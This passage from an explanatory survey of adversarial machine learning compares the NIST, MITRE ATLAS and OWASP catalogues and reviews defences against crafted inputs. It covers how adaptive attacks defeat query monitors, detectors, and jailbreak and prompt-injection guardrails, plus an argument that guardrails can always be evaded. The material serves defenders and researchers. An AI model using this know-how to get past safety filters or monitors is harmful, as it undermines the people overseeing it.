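The index has no evasion entry for generative AI, although NIST's online summary lists evasion among the attacks on generative systems. The perturbed tortoise photograph is therefore in much the same position as in ATLAS. Vassilev and colleagues say that many attacks on predictive systems also apply to generative ones, and they call the resilience of multimodal models an open challenge. It is probably sensible to classify by task, so that an attack on a model choosing between "publish" and "reject" counts as evasion, whatever else the model can do.

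### The November 2026 draft

On 9 November 2026, NIST published a draft successor, Special Publication 2400-102, and invited comments until 18 December. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and ways to mitigate them. An agentic system uses a model's output to take actions, such as running a program or sending a message, and feeds the results back to the model. The draft adds a separate index of attacks on these systems.

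In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues already warned that hostile material an agent reads while working could make it carry out an attacker's actions. But their index has only predictive and generative sections, so an attack on an agent has to share a code with attacks on ordinary chatbots. With a separate index for agents, NIST can distinguish a prompt that spoils an answer from one that causes an action. NIST's announcement does not list the new classes or mention any change to the evasion codes.

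Much of the structure seems unchanged. Vassilev and colleagues still arrange attacks by life-cycle stage, goal, capability and knowledge, and list "evasion" as a keyword. The most visible change is to the name of the subject, as the draft uses "SI", for super intelligence, in sentences where the 2025 edition had "AI".

NIST appears to have replaced the old term with the new one without limiting the draft to machines more capable than people. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that the agency last modified in September 2026, describes ordinary work on research, testing, guidelines and standards. Because of the change in terms, a search for "AI" could miss the new draft.

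NIST had asked the public about agent security earlier in the year. Its request in the Federal Register (2026) grouped indirect prompt injection with data poisoning as examples of attacks that expose a model to hostile data during use or training. According to the Technology Policy Institute (2026), guidance specific to agents was among the most common requests in the responses. Respondents cited MITRE ATLAS alongside NIST's frameworks and lists from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers.

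The 2025 edition remains the latest final version until NIST finishes the new publication. Citations of NISTAML codes should name the edition, because the final version of the new text could still differ from the draft.

### One attack in three catalogues

OWASP's Machine Learning Security Top Ten, a 2023 list of risks, begins with Input Manipulation Attack (ML01:2023), which includes adversarial examples. We can compare the three catalogues using the seller's attack on the original image classifier. The seller copies the web service's classifier by querying it, uses the copy to craft a photograph of a tortoise, tests the photograph on the service and uploads it to the marketplace, which publishes the tortoise as a frog.

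| Catalogue | Where the attack belongs | What the entries reveal | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | AML.T0040, AML.T0005.001, AML.T0043.002, AML.T0042, AML.T0047, AML.T0015 | Each step, including the preparation and the check | The size of the change, the number of queries and the harm to the marketplace |
| NIST AI 100-2e2025 | NISTAML.025 for the photograph, and arguably NISTAML.031 (model extraction) for the copy | The goal, the stage, and the access and knowledge required | The order of the steps and the check before the upload |
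| OWASP machine learning list | ML01:2023 | The general risk, with suggested remedies for developers | The proxy model, the kind of access and the steps |

An investigator can use the ATLAS entries to work out where the seller might have left traces. Three of the six techniques involve contact with the web service, which logs the queries. The same entries would apply whether the perturbation was barely visible or left the photograph looking badly damaged.

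NIST's classification makes it easier to compare this attack with others that need the same access. But it puts the copied model under privacy and the photograph under integrity, so the two codes do not show that one led to the other. Vassilev and colleagues make that connection in their text, explaining that extracting a model is often a step towards a stronger attack.

The OWASP list has the least detail, but it may be the most useful for a developer who has never heard of adversarial examples. A single entry lists remedies such as adversarial training and input validation, so the developer does not first have to work out whether the attacker used queries or a proxy.

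None of the three catalogues shows whether an attack would work again. An analyst comparing two incidents has to record the perturbation budget, number of queries and success rate separately.

The OWASP entry also changes if the marketplace switches to its vision-language model. OWASP has a separate list for language-model applications. Prompt injection is first on that list and includes instructions hidden in images. Another OWASP document lists ten core risks for agents, from most to least severe in experts' judgment. Misuse of an agent's tools and violations of its access controls are near the top. These categories concern what an agent can do after an attacker has misled it, so a developer could use them whether the attacker sent a prompt or a perturbed photograph.

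### Overlapping sub-techniques

ATLAS defines the five sub-techniques of crafting adversarial data by different criteria. The two optimization sub-techniques specify both a level of access and a method, and MITRE defines Black-Box Transfer as white-box optimization on a proxy model. Manual Modification specifies only a method, and Insert Backdoor Trigger depends on earlier poisoning.

One attack can therefore fit two sub-techniques. A seller who edits a photograph by hand and keeps querying the service until an edit works uses Manual Modification, but also relies on the access that defines Black-Box Optimization. Someone who crafts an image on several proxies and uses the target's answers to adjust their weights combines transfer with black-box optimization. When Gu and colleagues put a yellow note on a stop sign, they inserted a backdoor trigger and modified the input manually.

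Other attacks fit none of the five well. Suppose the seller buys a ready-made universal perturbation and adds it to every photograph with a simple program. The seller has no access to a model, performs no optimisation and edits nothing by hand. An analyst could record how the perturbation was made, but might have no way to find out.

A stricter scheme could separately record whether the attacker had full access to the target, query access or neither, whether they used gradients, outputs or their own judgement, and whether anyone had tampered with the model. This gives $3 \times 3 \times 2 = 18$ combinations. Each attack would fit only one combination if the analyst knew all three facts and the attacker had used only one method. However, several combinations would rarely occur, and investigators often know only that a strange file got past a model.

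MITRE could reply that ATLAS was never meant to sort attacks into exclusive classes. It models ATLAS on ATT&CK, which MITRE (2026) describes as a common language grounded in real-world observations. Defenders need names for behaviour they might recognise, and they can recognise one behaviour even if it overlaps with another. MITRE accepts overlap in ATT&CK as well. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* explains that when MITRE split Defense Evasion into two new tactics, it placed some techniques in both because real actions are not always clear-cut.

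This is a good reply for some of the sub-techniques. Thousands of nearly identical queries suggest Black-Box Optimization, and a defender can look for them without deciding whether the attacker also edited the first image by hand. A suspected backdoor trigger requires the defender to investigate where the model and its training data came from instead, so merging the two sub-techniques under one heading would make the catalogue less useful.

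The reply is weaker for White-Box Optimization and transfer from a public proxy, because the defender may see only the finished photograph, which might look the same either way. For a defender, these sub-techniques explain what could have happened, but there may be no behaviour to recognise. They are more useful to a red team, which knows what access it had and can report it.

Overlap also makes counts unreliable. If one analyst records two sub-techniques for an attack and another records one, a rise in "techniques observed" may come entirely from the first analyst's habits. Counting incidents instead avoids this, and each incident can still have every label the evidence supports.

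NIST's index has a similar problem, even though its classification separates access from goals. Black-box evasion (NISTAML.025) is a kind of evasion (NISTAML.022), and Vassilev and colleagues discuss it in the evasion chapter, but the index lists the two side by side. They associate black-box evasion with query access but also count transfer as a black-box method, and an attacker with a public proxy may never query the target. If the tortoise seller attacked this way, one analyst could choose NISTAML.022 and another NISTAML.025, and each could cite a passage in the taxonomy.

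## Defences and what a defender can observe

The marketplace and the web service can interfere with the seller's attack before, during and after crafting. In the July 2026 release of ATLAS, MITRE links eight mitigations directly to Craft Adversarial Data and two more only to White-Box Optimization. The table sorts them by the stage at which they act.

| Stage | Mitigations | What the defender can observe |
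|---|---|---|
| Withholding model details | Control Access to AI Models and Data at Rest (AML.M0005), AI Model Distribution Methods (AML.M0017) | Signs of a break-in, if the attacker has to steal the model |
| Limiting queries and outputs | Predictive AI Output Obfuscation (AML.M0002), Limit AI Service Query Volume and Rate (AML.M0004), Control Access to AI Models and Data in Production (AML.M0019) | The account and its queries |
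| Hardening the model | Predictive AI Model Hardening (AML.M0003), Predictive AI Ensembles (AML.M0006), Validate AI Model (AML.M0008) | Usually nothing, because a model that resists an attack just returns the right label |
| Screening inputs | Predictive AI Input Restoration (AML.M0010), Predictive AI Adversarial Input Detection (AML.M0015) | The submitted file, and an alert if a detector flags it |

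An attacker who downloads a public proxy model and computes a perturbation on their own machine leaves no trace until they deliver the crafted data. Hardening the marketplace's classifier does not expose the attempt. If the classifier correctly labels a crafted photograph "tortoise", the listing goes to a human reviewer like any other tortoise listing, and nobody learns that the seller attempted an attack.

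Some of these links overstate what the mitigation does. MITRE uses the same sentence to link hardening to all five sub-techniques, including Insert Backdoor Trigger. Training a model to withstand small perturbations gives little reason to expect it to ignore a trigger, such as a yellow square, that an attacker has trained it to respond to. Validation, which includes testing for triggers, is more relevant to that sub-technique.

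The list also leaves out defences that ATLAS files under related techniques. Limiting public information about a model appears under proxy building. Combining several sensors, which defends against stickers and other physical changes, appears under Evade AI Model and Physical Environment Access. Capping the computing resources a request can use, which limits the effect of sponge examples, appears under Resource-Intensive Queries.

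### Withholding details and limiting queries

MITRE suggests running models in the cloud instead of on customers' devices, and extracting their input features there too. In one ATLAS case study, local feature extraction helped researchers evade Kaspersky's malware detector. They had only black-box access to the cloud model, but the product extracted features on the user's computer, and they examined that part of the program to learn which features the model used. They then built a proxy model, and most of the files they crafted using it evaded the detector.

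A model's outputs can leak in unexpected places. The researchers who evaded Proofpoint's email protection trained their copy of its model on scores that the product had left in email headers. Output obfuscation would have meant removing those scores or making them less precise.

Hiding scores and limiting queries work better together. If the web service allowed each customer 1,000 queries a day, an attack needing the median number of queries for Inception v3 would take about 12 days with all the scores and more than seven years with only the top label. But recent methods that need fewer than 1,000 queries would finish within a day, and the limit would barely affect an attack that combines proxies with a few queries. MITRE says query limits may not stop attacks that need few requests or use an offline model, and warns that attackers may spread requests over several accounts.

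### Watching for related queries

An optimisation attack sends many nearly identical pictures, a pattern that a defender can see in the query log but that a query limit ignores. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed comparing each query with earlier ones. Blacklight, a system that Li, Shan and colleagues published in 2022, does this with little computation. It reduces every image to a short fingerprint, designed so that similar images share much of it, and rejects a query whose fingerprint overlaps too much with a stored one. Blacklight detected all eight attacks in the researchers' tests, often after a handful of queries. It compares images across accounts, so an attacker who opens a new account is still checked against the earlier queries.

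These results did not hold against attackers who knew about the monitoring. In 2023 Feng, Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight and similar systems against attacks adapted to the defence, and the attacks' success rates rose from almost zero to almost 100 percent. Monitoring still catches people who run published attacks unchanged, and it may make attacks harder for others. It cannot catch an attack that sends no queries before delivery, and it may flag honest sellers who upload several photos of the same animal.

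### Detecting a crafted input

A detector that examines one file at a time could in principle catch a transfer attack too. Training data for such detectors is easy to produce, and many early detectors did well against the attacks their designers had tried. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten of them and defeated them all. They concluded that the detectors relied mostly on properties of particular attacks, which adversarial examples in general need not share.

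Florian Tramèr later gave a theoretical reason for caution. Suppose a detector and classifier together accept clean images and, for every perturbation up to size $\varepsilon$, either reject the changed image or label it correctly. They can then be used to build a new classifier that withstands perturbations up to $\varepsilon/2$ without rejecting anything. Given an image, the new classifier searches everything within $\varepsilon/2$ for an image that the detector accepts, and returns the original classifier's label for that image. The search always succeeds because the clean original is within $\varepsilon/2$. Any image it finds is at most $\varepsilon$ from the original, so the label must be correct.

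If a detector is near-perfect against perturbations up to some size, then near-perfect classification is possible against perturbations up to half that size, although the classifier would be far too slow to use. Decades of work on spam filters and image networks have not achieved such accuracy, so there is reason to doubt a detector whose reported results are much better than those of the best hardened classifiers.

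Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose the marketplace receives a million photographs a day, of which 100 are crafted, and a detector catches 95 percent of the crafted photographs and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. Reviewers would receive 95 crafted photographs and about 10,000 ordinary ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be genuine. That rate may be acceptable if a false alarm takes a reviewer a few seconds, but it may be unacceptable if a false alarm stops a car.

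Input restoration cleans every image, for example by compressing it or removing noise, instead of raising alerts. This can remove a fragile perturbation, but the cleaned image still goes to a model with the same decision boundary. MITRE advises testing restoration against attackers who account for the cleaning step. Its record for hardening doesn't recommend equivalent testing, although hardening needs it just as much.

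### Adversarial training

Developers can also change the model itself. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it in 2017, replaces each training image with the worst version an attacker could make of it:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which the developer solves approximately with a few steps of PGD. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the resulting images. If the network recognises tortoises partly from a faint texture, the inner step reverses the texture, which raises the loss, and the outer step makes the network rely less on that texture. The developer repeats both steps for every batch, so the perturbations change as the network does. Training on a fixed collection of adversarial examples would mainly teach the network to handle that collection.

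Adversarial training with seven PGD steps takes about eight gradient computations per batch instead of one. It also usually lowers accuracy on clean images, probably because the network stops using patterns that are useful but easy to reverse. The protection is specific to the distance measure and perturbation budget used in training. For example, a hardened digit classifier failed when somebody drew a line across the image.

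RobustBench, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues started in 2020, ranks hardened image classifiers under the same conditions. It tests them with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. Three of the attacks use the model's gradients, and the fourth only queries the model. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still labels correctly under all four attacks. The table compares an ordinary network with two leading entries, one from Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) on CIFAR-10 and one from Liu and colleagues (2023) on ImageNet.

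| Model | Data set | $\ell_\infty$ budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| WideResNet-94-16, Bartoldson and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Swin-L, Liu and colleagues | ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.9% | 59.6% |

On CIFAR-10, this is a large improvement on the 45.8 percent that Mądry and colleagues measured under twenty PGD steps, and the loss of clean accuracy has nearly disappeared. Much of the gain came from bigger networks and millions of artificial training images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that robust accuracy would level off at about 90 percent with further scaling. They found a similar ceiling in a small test with people, because some perturbed images no longer clearly showed the original object. So the assumption that a small change preserves the true label has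 started to fail at this budget.

A robust accuracy of 73.7 percent gives less protection than it may seem to, because the seller can choose which photograph to use. Someone with full access has about a 26 percent chance of fooling the network with one photograph. With ten, the chance that at least one fools it would be about 95 percent if the network's failures were independent. Attacks on photographs of the same tortoise probably tend to succeed or fail together, so the true figure could be a good deal lower, though still above 26 percent.

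RobustBench excludes some defences, including those that behave randomly, because AutoAttack does not test them reliably. A buyer can therefore infer little about a defence's quality from its absence from the ranking.

### Randomized smoothing

AutoAttack can show that a model fails, but a model that survives it may still fail against a better attack. Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee that covers every attack within a stated distance. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) worked out the exact size of the guarantee.

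The method wraps an ordinary classifier $f$ in a new one, $g$. To label a photograph, $g$ adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies, runs $f$ on each, and returns the most common label. If there are two classes and $f$ gives the more common one with probability $p$, then no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ distance below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the label that $g$ returns. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius $R$ is about 0.64.

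The formula comes from the case where the boundary of $f$ is a flat plane at distance $R$ from the photograph. Only the part of the noise that points towards the plane matters, and it follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The noisy copy therefore stays on the tortoise side with probability $\Phi(R/\sigma)$. Setting this equal to $p$ and solving for $R$ gives the formula. An attacker who moves the photograph by less than $R$ leaves it on the tortoise side, so more than half the noisy copies still get that label. The boundary of a real network is not flat, but Cohen and colleagues proved that a flat one is the worst case for a given $p$, so the guarantee holds for any $f$, however large or complicated.

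Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a large network, so the operator has to estimate it. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies are classified as "tortoise", the lower bound for $p$ at 99.9 percent confidence is about 0.87, and the certified radius falls to about 0.56. Cohen and colleagues got tighter bounds by using 100,000 copies per image, which is too many for a marketplace to run on every upload.

More noise allows a larger certified radius but makes the photographs harder to recognise. On ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.25$, the smoothed classifier labelled 67 percent of the test images correctly, and 49 percent were both correctly labelled and certified at a radius of 0.5. With $\sigma = 1$, some images were certified at a radius of 3, but the classifier labelled only 44 percent correctly.

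A radius of 0.64 is small for a photograph. Spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, it changes each one by less than half a brightness step. An attacker who uses the full $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255, as in the transfer attacks on commercial models, can move the image an $\ell_2$ distance of about 24. The certificate does not cover that attack, although it might fail anyway.

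The certificate also does not show whether the label is right. If $g$ labels a tortoise "frog", the certificate for that wrong label can be just as strong. Rotating the photograph or putting a sticker on the shell usually changes the image by much more than $R$, which the certificate does not cover. A certificate for one photograph also does not apply to the next one the seller takes. The guarantee holds only for $g$, so a company that runs $f$ alone to save money loses it.

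### Formal verification

Smoothing certifies a label with high probability, whereas formal verification tries to prove that a particular network keeps its label for every input in a given region. A simple method replaces each pixel with a range, such as 0.49 to 0.51, and calculates the range of values that each unit in the network could then take. If the lowest possible score for "tortoise" is above the highest possible score for every other label, the proof is complete. If the ranges overlap, the result is inconclusive, and the verifier has to split the region into smaller cases.

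The number of cases can grow exponentially. In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete for a common type of network, so no known method solves every instance quickly. Their program, Reluplex, verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden units each. Later tools handle some networks with millions of parameters, particularly when the region is tiny or the developers trained the network to be easy to verify. Such training greatly reduces accuracy. By 2022 the best methods could prove about 40 percent of CIFAR-10 test images safe at a budget of 8/255, well below the 73.7 percent that withstood AutoAttack in 2024. Verification therefore suits a small controller with a precise specification better than the marketplace's classifier, because nobody can write down what makes a picture a tortoise.

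### Why published defences failed

Many defences without proofs of robustness looked strong at first but soon failed. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the first one's output probabilities, reportedly cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95 to 0.5 percent. Carlini and Wagner's 2016 attacks succeeded against it every time. MITRE still lists defensive distillation as a hardening technique alongside adversarial training and certified methods, so a developer choosing from that list could pick a defence that has already been broken.

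In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a single conference. Seven of them made the gradient useless to an attacker, for example by rounding the input or adding randomness. Standard attacks follow the gradient, so they fail against such defences even though adversarial inputs still exist. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defences that did not rely on this effect, held up.

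The paper also lists warning signs. An attack should not get weaker with more steps, and an attacker with full access to the model should do at least as well as one without it. If the attacker can change an image without limit and accuracy still does not fall to zero, something is wrong with the attack, since the attacker could replace a picture of a tortoise with one of a frog.

Developers can test a defence with an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of that defence, but even these tests can miss weaknesses. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen recent defences, most of which had already been tested this way by their own developers, and got past all thirteen. The developers' evaluations had often reused an attack suited to a different defence, or added complications that made the attack weaker. Developers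 also have a conflict of interest, because a successful attack on their own defence leaves them with nothing to publish.

Standardised tests can expose overstated claims of robustness. In 2020, Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, and ran it on more than 50 published models. In all but one case, they found lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. However, a fixed set of attacks cannot adapt to a new kind of defence, and developers may come to design defences specifically to pass the test.

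Several language model defences also proved weaker than first reported. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. For images, the *LAMP* attack succeeded in 2026 despite a published defence. This suggests a similar weakness in image defences, but one attack on one model is weak evidence.

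Some defences remain useful under adaptive tests. Better attacks since 2017 have reduced the measured robustness of adversarial training by a few percentage points, but it has kept most of its benefit. A buyer should ask who attacked the defence, what they knew about it and how long they tried. An evaluation that the defence's own developers ran with standard attacks deserves very little weight.

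### Vassilev's argument about guardrails

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) argues that no set of rules, however good, could stop every attack. The argument concerns guardrails, the filters and other controls that keep a language model from answering forbidden prompts, and it adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Apostol Vassilev works at NIST and is the first author of its taxonomy of attacks. IEEE Security & Privacy published the argument in May 2026 (Vassilev, 2026).

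The argument runs as follows:

1. An organisation has a policy that divides prompts into acceptable and forbidden ones. Its guardrails act as a checker, which accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify.
2. Prompts can be of any length, and there are infinitely many forbidden ones, because somebody can always make a forbidden request longer without changing what it asks for.
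3. Take a number $n$ and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt $x$ is longer than $n$ bits". Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
4. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for some forbidden prompt. A program could then go through all prompts and proofs in order and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
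5. That program is short. It consists of a fixed part plus the number $n$, which takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits to write down. If the fixed part has 10,000 bits and $n$ is a million, the program has about 10,020 bits. It would output a prompt that, according to the verified proof, no program of a million bits or fewer can output.
6. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement, although it is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

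Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. A second theorem extends the result to real models, which accept prompts of limited length. This limit makes the number of forbidden prompts finite, so a complete list of them could serve as a perfect filter. But nobody could make the list, because Earth lacks the resources to go through every prompt that fits in a modern model.

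The weak point is the step from unprovable statements to successful attacks. The checker cannot prove a fact about the length of programs, but a guardrail does not need that fact to block a prompt. Suppose the policy forbids every prompt that contains the word "tortoise". There are infinitely many such prompts, so the theorem applies to them, and for a large enough $n$ the checker cannot prove that any of them needs a program longer than $n$ bits. A one-line filter can still find the word every time. A guardrail that refuses every prompt is also completely secure, although it has no practical use.

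The conclusion also requires that the policy depend on what prompts mean and that no finite set of rules capture this. Vassilev supports this premise by noting that the same sentence can be a historical question, an academic one or a request for operational instructions, and that the context may not settle which. A harmful request can also resemble fiction or polite conversation. Vassilev cites a 2025 study that found nearly perfect success rates for prompt attacks on AI agents. These are good reasons, but they are observations about language and current systems. The case against fixed guardrails rests more on them, and on results like those of Nasr and colleagues, than on the theorem.

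### Continuous monitoring and updating

In June 2026, NIST cited the result in support of moving away from a "one and done" security model. The agency recommends that red teams constantly search for new adversarial prompts, that developers update guardrails against what they find, and that organisations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The proof does not include a method for finding a prompt that works, so defenders can still make the search harder, with the aim that finding a new exploit takes more resources than attackers have.

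This advice is sound even if the theorem proves less than NIST suggests, because it would also be right for a system whose weaknesses were merely numerous. Whether a defender can make an attack unaffordable depends on the attacker's method. An attack with label-only queries can cost thousands of dollars per photograph. Crafting on public proxies takes only minutes on a consumer graphics card, and restricting queries does not increase that time.

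Updating the classifier can also reveal past attacks. If the marketplace keeps its uploads, it can run each new version on old listings and review those whose label has changed. Some will be ordinary mistakes, but others may be crafted photographs that showed no sign of an attack when they were uploaded. People can also check listings at random, since a person can usually still see the tortoise. If reviewers look at 1 percent of published listings, a seller with one crafted photograph will probably go undetected, while a seller with 100 has about a 63 percent chance of being caught at least once.

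On 21 July 2026, MITRE added similar advice to ATLAS as the mitigation AI Red Team (AML.M0035). It involves repeating red-team exercises and turning confirmed failures into regression tests, so that later updates do not reintroduce those failures. MITRE links the mitigation to Evade AI Model but not to Craft Adversarial Data.

None of this conflicts with the certificates for small perturbations. A smoothing certificate guarantees only that the label of one photograph stays the same under changes within a radius $R$, while Vassilev's claim is about whether rules can correctly sort all possible prompts. A model could have a valid certificate for every photograph in the marketplace and still mislabel a tortoise photographed from an unusual angle.

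Certificates of this kind also exist for prompts. In 2023 Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues described erase-and-check, a procedure that runs a safety filter on a prompt and on shortened versions of it, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the filter recognises a harmful request without added text, the procedure is certain to block the same request with extra text at the end, up to a set length. The guarantee doesn't cover harmful requests that the filter fails to recognise, so a red team has to keep looking for those.
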